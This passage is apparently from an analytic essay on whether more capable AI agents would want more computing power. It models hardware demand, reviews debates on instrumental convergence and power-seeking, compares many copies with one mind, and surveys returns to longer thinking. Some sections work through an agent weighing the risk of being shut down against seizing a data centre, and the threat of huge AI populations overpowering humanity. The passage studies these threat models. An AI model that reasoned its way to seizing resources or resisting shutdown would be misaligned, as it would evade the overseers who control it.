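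If the agent needs only a fixed result that takes T units of useful thinking, it uses

C = T/e.

When a mind has a single fixed task, doubling its efficiency halves its demand for hardware. Most of the examples for the low-compute view involve such a task, either one board or one pair of matrices.

Now suppose the returns are logarithmic, so that the value of the agent's thinking is a × ln(eC), where a sets how much the agent cares. Another unit of hardware adds a/C to that value. The agent stops buying when this equals the price, which gives

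C = a/p.

The efficiency e no longer appears because ln(eC) equals ln(e) + ln(C), so greater efficiency gives the agent a fixed bonus and doesn't change what it gains by adding hardware. If the agent in the earlier example, which stopped at about 43 units of compute, became twice as efficient, it would score 0.3 points more and still stop at about 43 units.

If the value is instead the square root of eC, another unit of hardware adds half the square root of e/C. Setting this equal to the price gives

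C = e/(4p^2),

so doubling the agent's efficiency now doubles its demand.

With a price of 5 cents, T = 100 and a = $5, all three agents start out with the same amount of hardware:

| Value of thinking | Hardware at e = 1 | At e = 2 | At e = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed result | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |

The square root is one of a family of curves in which value grows as (eC)^k, with k between 0 and 1. Demand for hardware then grows as e^(k/(1 − k)). An agent that becomes twice as efficient buys only 8% more hardware if k = 0.1, but 512 times as much if k = 0.9. Returns diminish on all these curves, so that fact alone is very little help in predicting how much hardware a smarter agent would want.

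Even when the curve of performance is fixed, an agent's demand for compute also depends on how much it values better results. Suppose an agent's score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in compute. If every point is worth the same to the agent, its efficiency doesn't affect how much hardware it buys. But if each point multiplies the value of the result by about 3.2, value grows as the square root of compute, and a smarter, more efficient agent buys more. Altman claims that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources and that its economic value rises much faster. If both claims were right, they would point to higher demand.

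Whether a smarter mind wants more hardware depends on the shape of the returns and on its goals. The convergence argument doesn't settle this, because "wanting more" can mean accepting free hardware or buying more at a given price. The agents with logarithmic and square-root returns would both accept any amount of free hardware, since a little more always helps. That is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom argue. But at 5 cents a unit, both agents buy 100 units when e = 1, and only one of them buys more after becoming smarter.

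### Goals that an agent can finish

Many goals are easy to satisfy. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips needs a modest computer for a short time, and a smarter agent needs it for less time. Bostrom himself gives reasons why an agent might not want to be more intelligent. It may have access to reliable expert advice, or the drawbacks of extra processing may outweigh its benefits. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

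But Bostrom also argues that the 32-paperclip agent might never stop acquiring resources. It can't be completely certain that it has made exactly 32 paperclips that meet the specification, so it could use more resources to keep checking. He grants that the benefit of each further test falls steeply, but says the agent would continue as long as testing has no downside that matters to it and it has no better option.

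That condition makes a big difference. Suppose success is worth $1,000 to the agent, it starts with 10% doubt that it has succeeded, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth $90, the second $9, and the third 90 cents. At $1 per check, the agent stops after two. If it becomes ten times as efficient, so that a check costs 10 cents, it makes a third check and then stops, because a fourth would be worth only 9 cents. The three checks together use 85% less hardware than the original two. Even if success were worth 10^30 dollars, the agent would stop after 29 checks at $1 each.

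These numbers are based on the assumption that each check is as good at finding the remaining errors as the one before. If several checks miss the same errors, more doubt remains, but repeating the check also achieves less. Small doubts give an agent some use for more computing power, but no reason to use much of it unless computing is practically free.

Designers might also build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon suggested this in 1956 and called it satisficing. It would remove the pressure to keep improving a plan, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal could count as a good enough plan, and that agent might not satisfice.

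Open-ended goals are different because an agent can't finish them. It can always calculate more digits of pi or prove another theorem. If an agent has several goals that are easy to satisfy and one that is open-ended, it can satisfy the easy ones and put its remaining resources into the open-ended one, even if it cares about that goal only slightly. So I. J. Good's stopping rule may end many individual lines of thought without ending the agent's demand for computing power.

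### What it costs to get more

Resources are harmless in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, but a real data centre needs power, repairs and protection. Trying to take one over may also provoke somebody into shutting the agent down. Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways of acquiring or using resources may often find it isn't worth investing in more. The same may be true of an agent with equally powerful competitors, especially if they have already claimed the available resources.

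An agent that is close to finishing its task has little reason to take such risks. Suppose it has a 90% chance of success with its current hardware, and that seizing more would guarantee success unless someone shut it down first, which has a 10% chance of happening. Its chance of success would still be 90%, so it would gain nothing. The same gamble could be attractive to an agent with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible. If the extra hardware doubled the number it could prove, and being shut down meant proving none, the expected number would rise by 80%.

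Buying or renting hardware is less risky than stealing it, and an agent can also ask its owner for more. Much of the debate about instrumental convergence is about whether machines would seize power. That is a much stronger claim than saying they would find a use for more computing power.

### What the philosophers dispute

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, disputes that a chess algorithm would seek more computing power. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, which only choose among legal moves and cannot acquire hardware. But Omohundro's argument is about systems powerful enough to plan actions in the world and consider their own hardware in those plans. An AI agent with a budget and a cloud computing account is closer to his chess robot than an ordinary chess program is.

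Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing power would be useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him reach many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He reports asking OpenAI's older model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused on moral grounds, though an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do when it could act.

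Thorstad's argument is stronger against the bank robbery than against the demand for computing. He says he very much hopes to be paid every month. Similarly, an agent with scruples like his could still buy or request as much hardware as its goals justified. Its other values would limit how it got the hardware, and perhaps how much it would take from other users.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, questions whether the useful means are as universal as Bostrom suggests. He uses decision theory to study an agent whose desires are chosen at random, and concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement or the acquisition of resources. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), his argument is that random desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. One bias he finds is towards choices that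 "afford more choices later on". Computing power seems to keep options open in this way, since the same chips can be used to plan a journey or search for a proof. Critics reply that his models leave out the kind of action that matters most here, getting into a better position now to pursue a goal later.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis. It also assumes no knowledge of the agent's goals, and treats the agent as choosing a path through a tree of decisions and chance events. Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, an agent choosing between a thousand more chips and a chemistry laboratory will take the chips if it wants to prove theorems, but may prefer the laboratory if it wants to test a drug. We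 can't tell from the thesis alone which option gives it more power. Tarsney finds that we can predict more from the thesis when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and such an agent might not have to choose between the chips and the laboratory.

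## The case for and against many copies

An agent that acquires more hardware can use it to let one mind think for longer, train a larger mind, or start more copies of the mind it already has. Writers on AI argued for copies long before anyone could run them, mainly because copies take few resources to make.

### Why a second mind is cheap

In a 2012 survey of the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala included copying. A digital population can grow as fast as it gets hardware, and once one member learns a skill, the others can copy it.

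In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which employers can copy their workers, who are software emulations of scanned human brains. He expects most workers to be copies of the few hundred most productive people. An employer has little reason to hire the thousandth-best lawyer if a copy of the best one costs the same to run. The workers would also start short-lived copies of themselves, which Hanson calls spurs, to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. A spur starts with everything the original knew when it was copied, so nobody has to brief it.

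Language models can already be copied partway through a task. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tokens of program code to understand a fault. This takes about 2 × 10^16 operations if the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. The agent can then split into twenty copies that each test a different repair. All of them start from the stored result of that one reading, whereas twenty human engineers would each have to read the code.

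The hardware that trains a model can also run many copies of it. If a training run of 10^25 operations lasts 100 days, the chips do about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. A copy with 100 billion weights in use that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations per second, so the same chips could run more than 100,000 copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used this argument in 2024 when he predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected that the training hardware of about 2027 could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that, because AIs can be copied this way, we should judge the abilities of the whole group and not just the intelligence of one member.

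Large numbers of copies could matter even if none is smarter than a person. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* quotes an analogy from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. He imagines a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. He argues that we would be right to worry about them, so we should also worry about that many AIs.

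### What copies add to an organisation

Human organisations spend a lot of effort supervising people whose interests differ from their employer's. Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that groups of copied emulations could avoid much of this work by acting as "superorganisms", whose members would accept being deleted for the good of the group. He expected such groups to outcompete ordinary organisations. His argument depends on the copies staying loyal to the group as their experiences diverge.

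Patel's essay on automated firms adds that a company could copy a whole team that works well, including its habits and unwritten knowledge. Human companies find this very hard, which is one reason a successful firm's new branch is often worse than the original.

Supporters of copying also say that it makes a mind harder to destroy. A mind that exists in only one data centre, with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, has a 1% chance of being lost that year. If it exists in three such data centres and the fires are independent, the chance is one in a million. But stored copies are enough for this, and they need disk space but almost no computation. A single mind that runs across several sites can have the same protection. So the risk of destruction gives an agent a reason to keep many copies of its weights, but not to run them all.

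Distance is a better reason to run copies. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a mind that works on both planets needs something on each that can make quick decisions alone. Dividing work among several agents can also save resources when most of the work is simple, because an agent that sorts mail doesn't need the abilities of one that proves theorems. But then the mind would want smaller and simpler helpers, not full copies of itself.

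### Is advanced intelligence always social?

All these arguments treat copies as extra labour. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2026 that intelligence itself depends on groups. They say human intelligence is already collective and comes from people with different perspectives interacting. They expect advanced AI to be plural and social too, and closely tied to human society. Similarly, the economist Glen Weyl said in a talk reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of human societies.

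Minsky applied a similar idea to the individual mind. In 1986 he proposed that a mind consists of many small processes that need no intelligence of their own and produce intelligence only when connected in the right ways (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*).

These ideas support teams more clearly than copies. Minsky's processes are specialised parts, and a mind made of a million identical ones wouldn't work. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, draw on research about organisations and the philosophy of science to argue that deep breakthroughs will come from groups of AI agents that differ in what they know and how they think, rather than from single agents. Copies of one model, however, start with the same knowledge and often make the same mistakes. Giving them different instructions and files can make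 them more varied, but it isn't clear by how much.

Groups can also make their members' judgement worse, as Petter Holme (2026) argues in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and his colleagues. In experiments by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, randomly paired copies of a language model picked a word from a shared list and earned a reward when they matched. Over many rounds, some groups settled on the word that their members disfavoured when asked alone.

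### Naam's objection

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that copies would add much even if they worked together without such trouble. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, grants that they can solve many problems faster but argues that they do much less to make harder problems solvable, and that these gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. He finds that at 100 agents, the gains measured in experiments are already far lower than those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, a rapid process in which AI keeps improving AI. When he extends the curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

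In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam argues that widespread access to many different models would be safer than a single dominant one. His doubts are about what the copies can achieve. He says that the data are thinner than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems among agents could change his conclusion. His essay ends with measures to track and predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a test of his view.

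He also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. If that relationship held steadily, doubling the tokens would increase the number of experiments by about 7%. However, experiments need chips of their own, so a chip shortage could produce the same figures even if every extra copy had good ideas. Researchers also use tokens for much besides planning experiments. The figures show that OpenAI needed more than additional thinking, but they are weak evidence about whether copies can solve harder problems.

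### How much faster is a team?

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of how much extra copies help. A team of four copies needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each copy therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the copies work at the same time, the team could finish in about half the time. More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents improves performance as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens.

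Economists use a similar formula for human research. If n agents each write the same number of tokens, the team is worth as much as one agent writing n^λ times that number. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how far the workers get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 1 they would lose nothing, and at λ = 0 extra workers would be useless. Ord's range of 3 to 5 corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7. To match a single agent, a team then needs n^(1 − λ) times as many tokens in total, and finishes n^λ times sooner:

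| Copies | Total tokens at λ = 0.5 | Speedup at λ = 0.5 | Total tokens at λ = 0.7 | Speedup at λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 times | 2 | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 | 4 times | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 | 16 times | 630 |

If λ doesn't fall as teams grow, 10,000 copies could do in two months to a year what would take one copy a century. At this scale, solving problems faster begins to amount to solving harder ones, because a problem that takes a century is out of reach for anyone who needs the answer this decade. Ord had hoped his estimate of λ would be lower, and thinks that teams this effective could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

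### Is Naam's unit fair?

Naam's charts set each curve's gain from one to ten agents equal to 1, so that experiments that measured different things can share a scale. A curve that reaches 2 at 100 agents gained as much from 10 to 100 agents as from 1 to 10. But this scaling hides how large the first gain was and makes the comparison depend heavily on what each curve measures.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and a team's test score rises with the logarithm of its useful work. The table gives the team's work and score curves in Naam's unit, along with two curves for copies that attempt a problem independently and succeed if any one of them does.

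| What the curve measures | At 100 agents | At a billion agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful work of the team | 5 | 84,000 |
| Test score of the same team | 2 | 9 |
| Chance of success if each copy has a 10% chance | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success if each copy has a 0.1% chance | 10.5 | 112 |

The same team performance comes to 84,000 units by one measure and 9 by the other. Models of economic growth usually count research effort, whereas AI experiments usually report test scores. If Naam's comparison mixes the two, much of the gap at a billion agents could come from the choice of measure rather than from a mistake about how well agents work together.

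The last two rows show a further problem. A chance of success can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten. If each copy has a 10% chance, the first ten copies make most of the possible gain, but if each has a 0.1% chance, most of the gain comes after the first hundred. An easy test can therefore make extra copies look nearly useless even if they would help a lot on a harder one.

A fairer measure, which Ord uses, would be how many times more tokens a single agent would need to match the team. This measure has no upper limit, but it doesn't work when a single agent can't reach the result at all. Naam's basic worry would still apply. If success on hard problems rises with the logarithm of effort, going from one copy to a billion brings only nine times the gain of going from one to ten.

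Extending the curves to a billion agents is risky in any case. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, is widely credited to a team of 10,000 agents, and a billion is 100,000 times as many. In the Copenhagen word game, the outcome became effectively certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The game tests agreement rather than problem-solving, but it shows that small groups can be a poor guide to large ones. This problem affects forecasts of huge gains as much as it affects Naam's argument.

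### Problems that one copy can't solve

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence against Naam. The researchers gave copies of a model a shared directory for messages and results, without assigning roles, and compared them with copies that worked alone. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of tasks that require solving unfamiliar problems, a team did as well as about four times as many independent copies, and this advantage grew with team size. A team of 33 solved 8.0% of the tasks, while the best results of 33 independent copies came to 4.6%. The teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

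The gains carried over to work closer to research. Four copies working together wrote a program of 1,957 bytes that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four copies working separately needed 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution needed 2,461. Sharing helped because each copy could use the others' breakthroughs.

This counts against the claim that copies bring only speed, but it doesn't show how far the gains go, since a team of 33 still failed on 92% of the ARC-AGI-3 tasks. Park and colleagues also found that independent copies may do better when compute is limited or when nobody can clearly measure progress. With a byte count, every copy can see immediately whether a change helped, but someone working on a new theory may not know for months.

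Other results are more mixed. Huxiu's *GraphWorkflow 提速 62.5% 后，Agent 蜂群真正要解决的是组织问题* (2026) reports a study in which teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on some tasks and 70% worse on others. Teams were much less likely to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, a better model gains less from copies on any given task, though copies may still help with the harder tasks it can now attempt.

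### One mind or many on the same hardware

When an agent's hardware is fixed, each copy it adds leaves less computing power for the others. If the agent has a fixed number of tokens to use and no deadline, it would get more done with a single copy, according to Ord's estimate. A hundred copies sharing the tokens equally would do only as much useful work as one copy with between a tenth and a quarter of the total.

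One copy can't use a whole data centre. It has to write each token before it can start the next, and for each one the chips must read all the weights from memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A single copy needs only about one operation per byte, so most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle. If the chip runs several copies at once, it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each copy. It also has to read each copy's context, so the number of copies that can share a chip this way is often well below 300.

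Suppose the hardware can run 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, or one copy at 200. In a day the single copy writes 17 million tokens and the 1,000 copies write 4.3 billion. At λ = 0.5, the team does as much useful work as one copy would with 137 million tokens, eight times what the single copy does. At λ = 0.7, it does 31 times as much. The team gets more done even though it wastes most of its tokens on duplicated effort, because the single copy leaves so much of the hardware unused.

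The agent could instead use that hardware to run a larger mind. A model with ten times as many weights in use needs about ten times the computation per token, so the agent could run a tenth as many copies. On a problem that the small model solves once in a thousand attempts and the large one solves once in ten, one attempt by the large model has a 10% chance of success, compared with about 1% for ten attempts by the small one. If the small model succeeds once in twenty attempts and the large one three times in ten, ten small copies have the better chance, about 40% against 30%, provided the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise the right answer. If the small model never succeeds alone, more independent attempts won't help.

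The agent also has to train the larger mind. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. Hardware that trained the present model in 100 days would need about 27 years to train the larger one. So unless someone else has already trained a better model, the agent's practical choice for the next few months is between thinking longer and running more copies.

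A human comparison is the 1999 chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to discuss each move and then voted on it. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone. Its size helped, but much of its strength came from recognising a few strong young players and often following their advice.

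An agent can combine the two approaches in a similar way. Patel imagines a firm that uses an enormous amount of compute for one central mind, which acts as chief executive, while copies do the rest. This would make sense if a few decisions mattered much more than the others and couldn't be divided up.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree most directly about λ. Supporters of copying need it to stay well above zero in teams of millions, while Naam's pessimism would be justified if it fell towards zero as teams grew. λ could rise as people learn to organise agents better. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) reports that the software company Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent team each build the database program SQLite from scratch. The new version coordinated its agents better and reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

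They also disagree about how long one mind can usefully keep thinking. If a single copy gets stuck after a day, even an inefficient team may be worth running for longer. If it can make steady progress for a year, the extra tokens are worthwhile only if the team finishes sooner.

Some of the disagreement is about how much of the work can be done in parallel. In *Language model teams as distributed systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) find that the gains from larger teams follow the same laws as the gains from linking many computers, and that the structure of the task limits them. Extra copies can do very little on a problem where each step depends on the one before. Nobody knows how much of the work on the hardest scientific problems is like that.

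Finally, supporters assume a thousand copies will have more good ideas than ten. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) scores simulated teams on the share of steps they finish and the value of the best step they find. A team of near-identical thinkers could do very well on the first score but barely improve on the second.

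## How quickly extra computation stops paying on hard problems

Running several copies makes most sense when a single copy would gain little by thinking for longer. The gain depends on the problem, but in chess programs, random guessing and language models, each tenfold increase in computation adds roughly the same amount to the result. Simple arithmetic explains why this pattern is so common and when a mind can avoid it.

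### Why returns so often look logarithmic

A planner that examines all 30 possible moves at every step must check 30 positions to plan one step ahead, 900 to plan two and 27,000 to plan three. Each extra step multiplies the work by 30, so a thousand times more compute adds only about two steps of lookahead. If each step is worth the same, the returns to compute are logarithmic.

A writer who drafts several opening lines and keeps the best one gets even less from extra effort. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, so that about one in six is more than one standard deviation above average. The best of 10 drafts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The gain from n drafts grows roughly as √(2 ln n), which is slower than logarithmic growth. This formula slightly overestimates the gain for these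 numbers of drafts, giving 3.7 for 1,000. The writer also has to recognise the best draft, which takes more work when there are more drafts to compare.

Other problems have only right and wrong answers. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a checker reliably recognises right answers. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. At first, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of success, as when going from 100 to 200. After several thousand, further attempts add almost nothing to that chance.

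A mixed set of such problems can give logarithmic returns, even though a single one doesn't. Suppose there are 100 problems in five groups of 20. The chance of solving a problem on each attempt is one in 10 in the first group, one in 100 in the second, and so on down to one in 100,000 in the fifth.

| Attempts per problem | Best score, in standard deviations | Chance of solving a problem at 0.1% per attempt | Problems solved in the mixed set of 100 |
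| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% | 15 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% | 55 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | nearly 100% | 75 |

Each tenfold increase in computation solves the rest of one group of problems and some of the next, which adds 20 to the total. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain the smooth curves of real AI agents in much the same way, by adding up S-shaped curves for individual tasks. They also find that an agent needs a fairly predictable number of tokens for any given task, so luck plays a smaller part in one long run than in a series of independent guesses.

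### How better judgement changes the curve

If the planner gets better at judging moves and can ignore all but 3 of the 30, a thousandfold increase in compute lets it plan about 6.3 more steps ahead instead of 2. It also needs far less compute for a plan of fixed length. To look four steps ahead, it examines 81 final positions instead of 810,000.

Better judgement changes the earlier calculation of how much hardware an agent would buy, because it makes the returns curve steeper. With logarithmic returns, an agent that became more efficient bought the same amount as before, because efficiency only added a fixed bonus. But if each step of lookahead has a fixed value, a planner that considers 3 moves at each step will buy about 3.1 times as much hardware, at the same price, as one that considers 30. So a smarter planner can need a ten-thousandth of the compute for the old task and still want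 three times as much in total.

The calculation assumes that the planner never throws out the best move. If it does so at 5% of steps, it has about a one-in-four chance of losing the best six-step plan, and searching deeper won't recover it.

Some improvements reduce the compute needed without making the curve steeper. If a better mind has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt instead of 0.1%, it needs about 100 attempts instead of 1,000 for a 63% chance of success. That takes a tenth as much compute, but on a mixed set of problems the better mind still gains the same amount from each further tenfold increase in compute.

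### When thoughts build on each other

A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most 40 tries. Adding a fifth wheel multiplies the work by ten without clicks, but adds only ten tries with them. When the wheels click, twice as much work opens a lock with twice as many wheels, so returns don't diminish.

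This is the main reason to expect better than logarithmic returns to reasoning. A programmer who can run each part of a program, or a mathematician who can check each step of a proof, gets feedback along the way, as with the clicking lock. A search becomes hopeless when the thinker learns nothing until the whole answer is complete. Most real problems are probably somewhere in between, giving clear feedback at a few points and none for long stretches.

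Returns can also be better if ideas vary much more in value than a bell curve allows. If the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls as 1/x^2, the value of the best of n ideas grows on average as the square root of n, so a hundred times as many ideas yields a best idea worth ten times as much. Patents are similarly uneven, with most worth almost nothing and a few worth fortunes. But a mind benefits from a rare brilliant idea only if it can recognize it without spending years on each of the others.

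### Chess ratings and self-improvement

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, in a series of posts for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in their games. The best programs' ratings had risen almost linearly, by about 50 points a year, for more than thirty years, while computers became exponentially faster and the programs' algorithms improved at a similar rate.

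Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like chess. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. A machine that improved by 44% a year for a century would become about 10^16 times as intelligent. If it started at that rate but followed one version of Felten's equation, it would become about 180 times as intelligent over the century, and by then it would be improving by only about 1% a year. Felten said that nobody could know whether machine design is like chess, but he found it very plausible because of his background in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take.

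Readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is actually exponential progress. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 every year. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential, but argued that Elo is the natural scale for chess because chess officials adopted it long before this debate. One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that chess results only show which players are better, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks had natural measures, such as the error rate in recognising images.

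Liedes's point is a serious problem for the argument, because the same programs on the same hardware have logarithmic returns on one scale and much better returns on another. The only way to choose between the scales is to ask what purpose the wins serve.

Felten also pointed out that chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Ken Regan's research put perfect play at a rating of around 3600, and the best programs were already at 3400 to 3500, so progress would soon level off however it was measured. That argument holds for chess, but science has no known equivalent of perfect play.

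### Gwern's reply to arguments from complexity

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen answers a wider set of arguments that hard problems will keep AI weak. One comes from Naam, who argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could at least copy itself, producing an equally intelligent mind with almost no effort. This reply refutes the 70% figure, but not Naam's underlying claim that each further gain takes more work than the last.

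Gwern replies more generally that the theorems cited in these arguments are mostly about exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. The number of possible tours through 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour for a set of that size. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, close enough that a delivery company would gain little from shortening it further.

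An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people if their owner puts barcodes on the floor. Spies who can't break a cipher may be able to steal the key or read the message before its sender encrypts it. Freivalds's check on a matrix product is a similar shortcut.

Gwern adds that an AI can use faster code and more hardware, which complexity theory ignores. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, a thousand times more computation handles a problem about 32 times as large, but if the work doubles with every item added, the same increase allows only about ten more items. In the second case, an agent has to approximate the answer or find a way to avoid having to solve the problem.

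Gwern also argues that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, had peaked at about 2882. The gap implies Komodo would take about 94% of the points in single games, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a player who wins only 55% of games, with no draws, wins 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches.

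These examples show that slow gains in skill can have large effects. They don't show that self-improvement speeds up, so they are consistent with Felten's doubt that it does. Contests give an agent another reason to want computing power, because it has to keep ahead of its rivals even if each extra unit improves its play only slightly. But if all the competitors double their hardware, none of them gains an advantage.

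### Ord's reading of the 2024 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. An accompanying chart showed its accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rising in a straight line as it thought for longer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord pointed out that the chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic. Each step along it multiplied the compute, so the compute needed for each further gain rose exponentially.

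Ord compared the chart with experiments in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. Those results also formed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. He guessed that o1 outperformed this brute-force method, but the chart offered little evidence for this, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the axis.

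Ord proposed testing for real progress by checking whether a new model's curve of score against compute rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score. He was less interested in a model that reaches the same scores with less compute, which only moves the whole curve to the left. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game programs skip moves that can't affect their choice. At its best, it halves the exponent in the amount of compute the search needs. With a thousand times more compute, the planner with 30 possible moves at each step could then look about four steps further ahead instead of two.

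Moves to the left, which make the same score cheaper, have mattered more than this ranking suggests. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, Ord put the price at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. He expected the price to take about five years to fall a thousandfold, but the price of a similar score fell nearly 400-fold in the first year.

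Longer thinking also compares well with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's test data to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

### What longer thinking achieved in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers could follow a single model's score over a far wider range of thinking time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On five of their tests, they let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit answers repeatedly. The last column below converts their results into the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming logarithmic returns.

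| Test | Tokens, from | Tokens, to | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
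| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the budget hardly rose, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, using 600 times more tokens improved scores by almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is an average over models that differed widely, and it is based on only twelve problems.

Thinking for longer seems to help most when the agent can find out whether it is on the right track. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) found a similar difference on 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73% of them by reasoning alone and 93% by revising its program using outside feedback. With 20,000 tokens, the versions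 with feedback solved nearly all of them, while reasoning alone and picking the best of several attempts both stopped improving well below that level.

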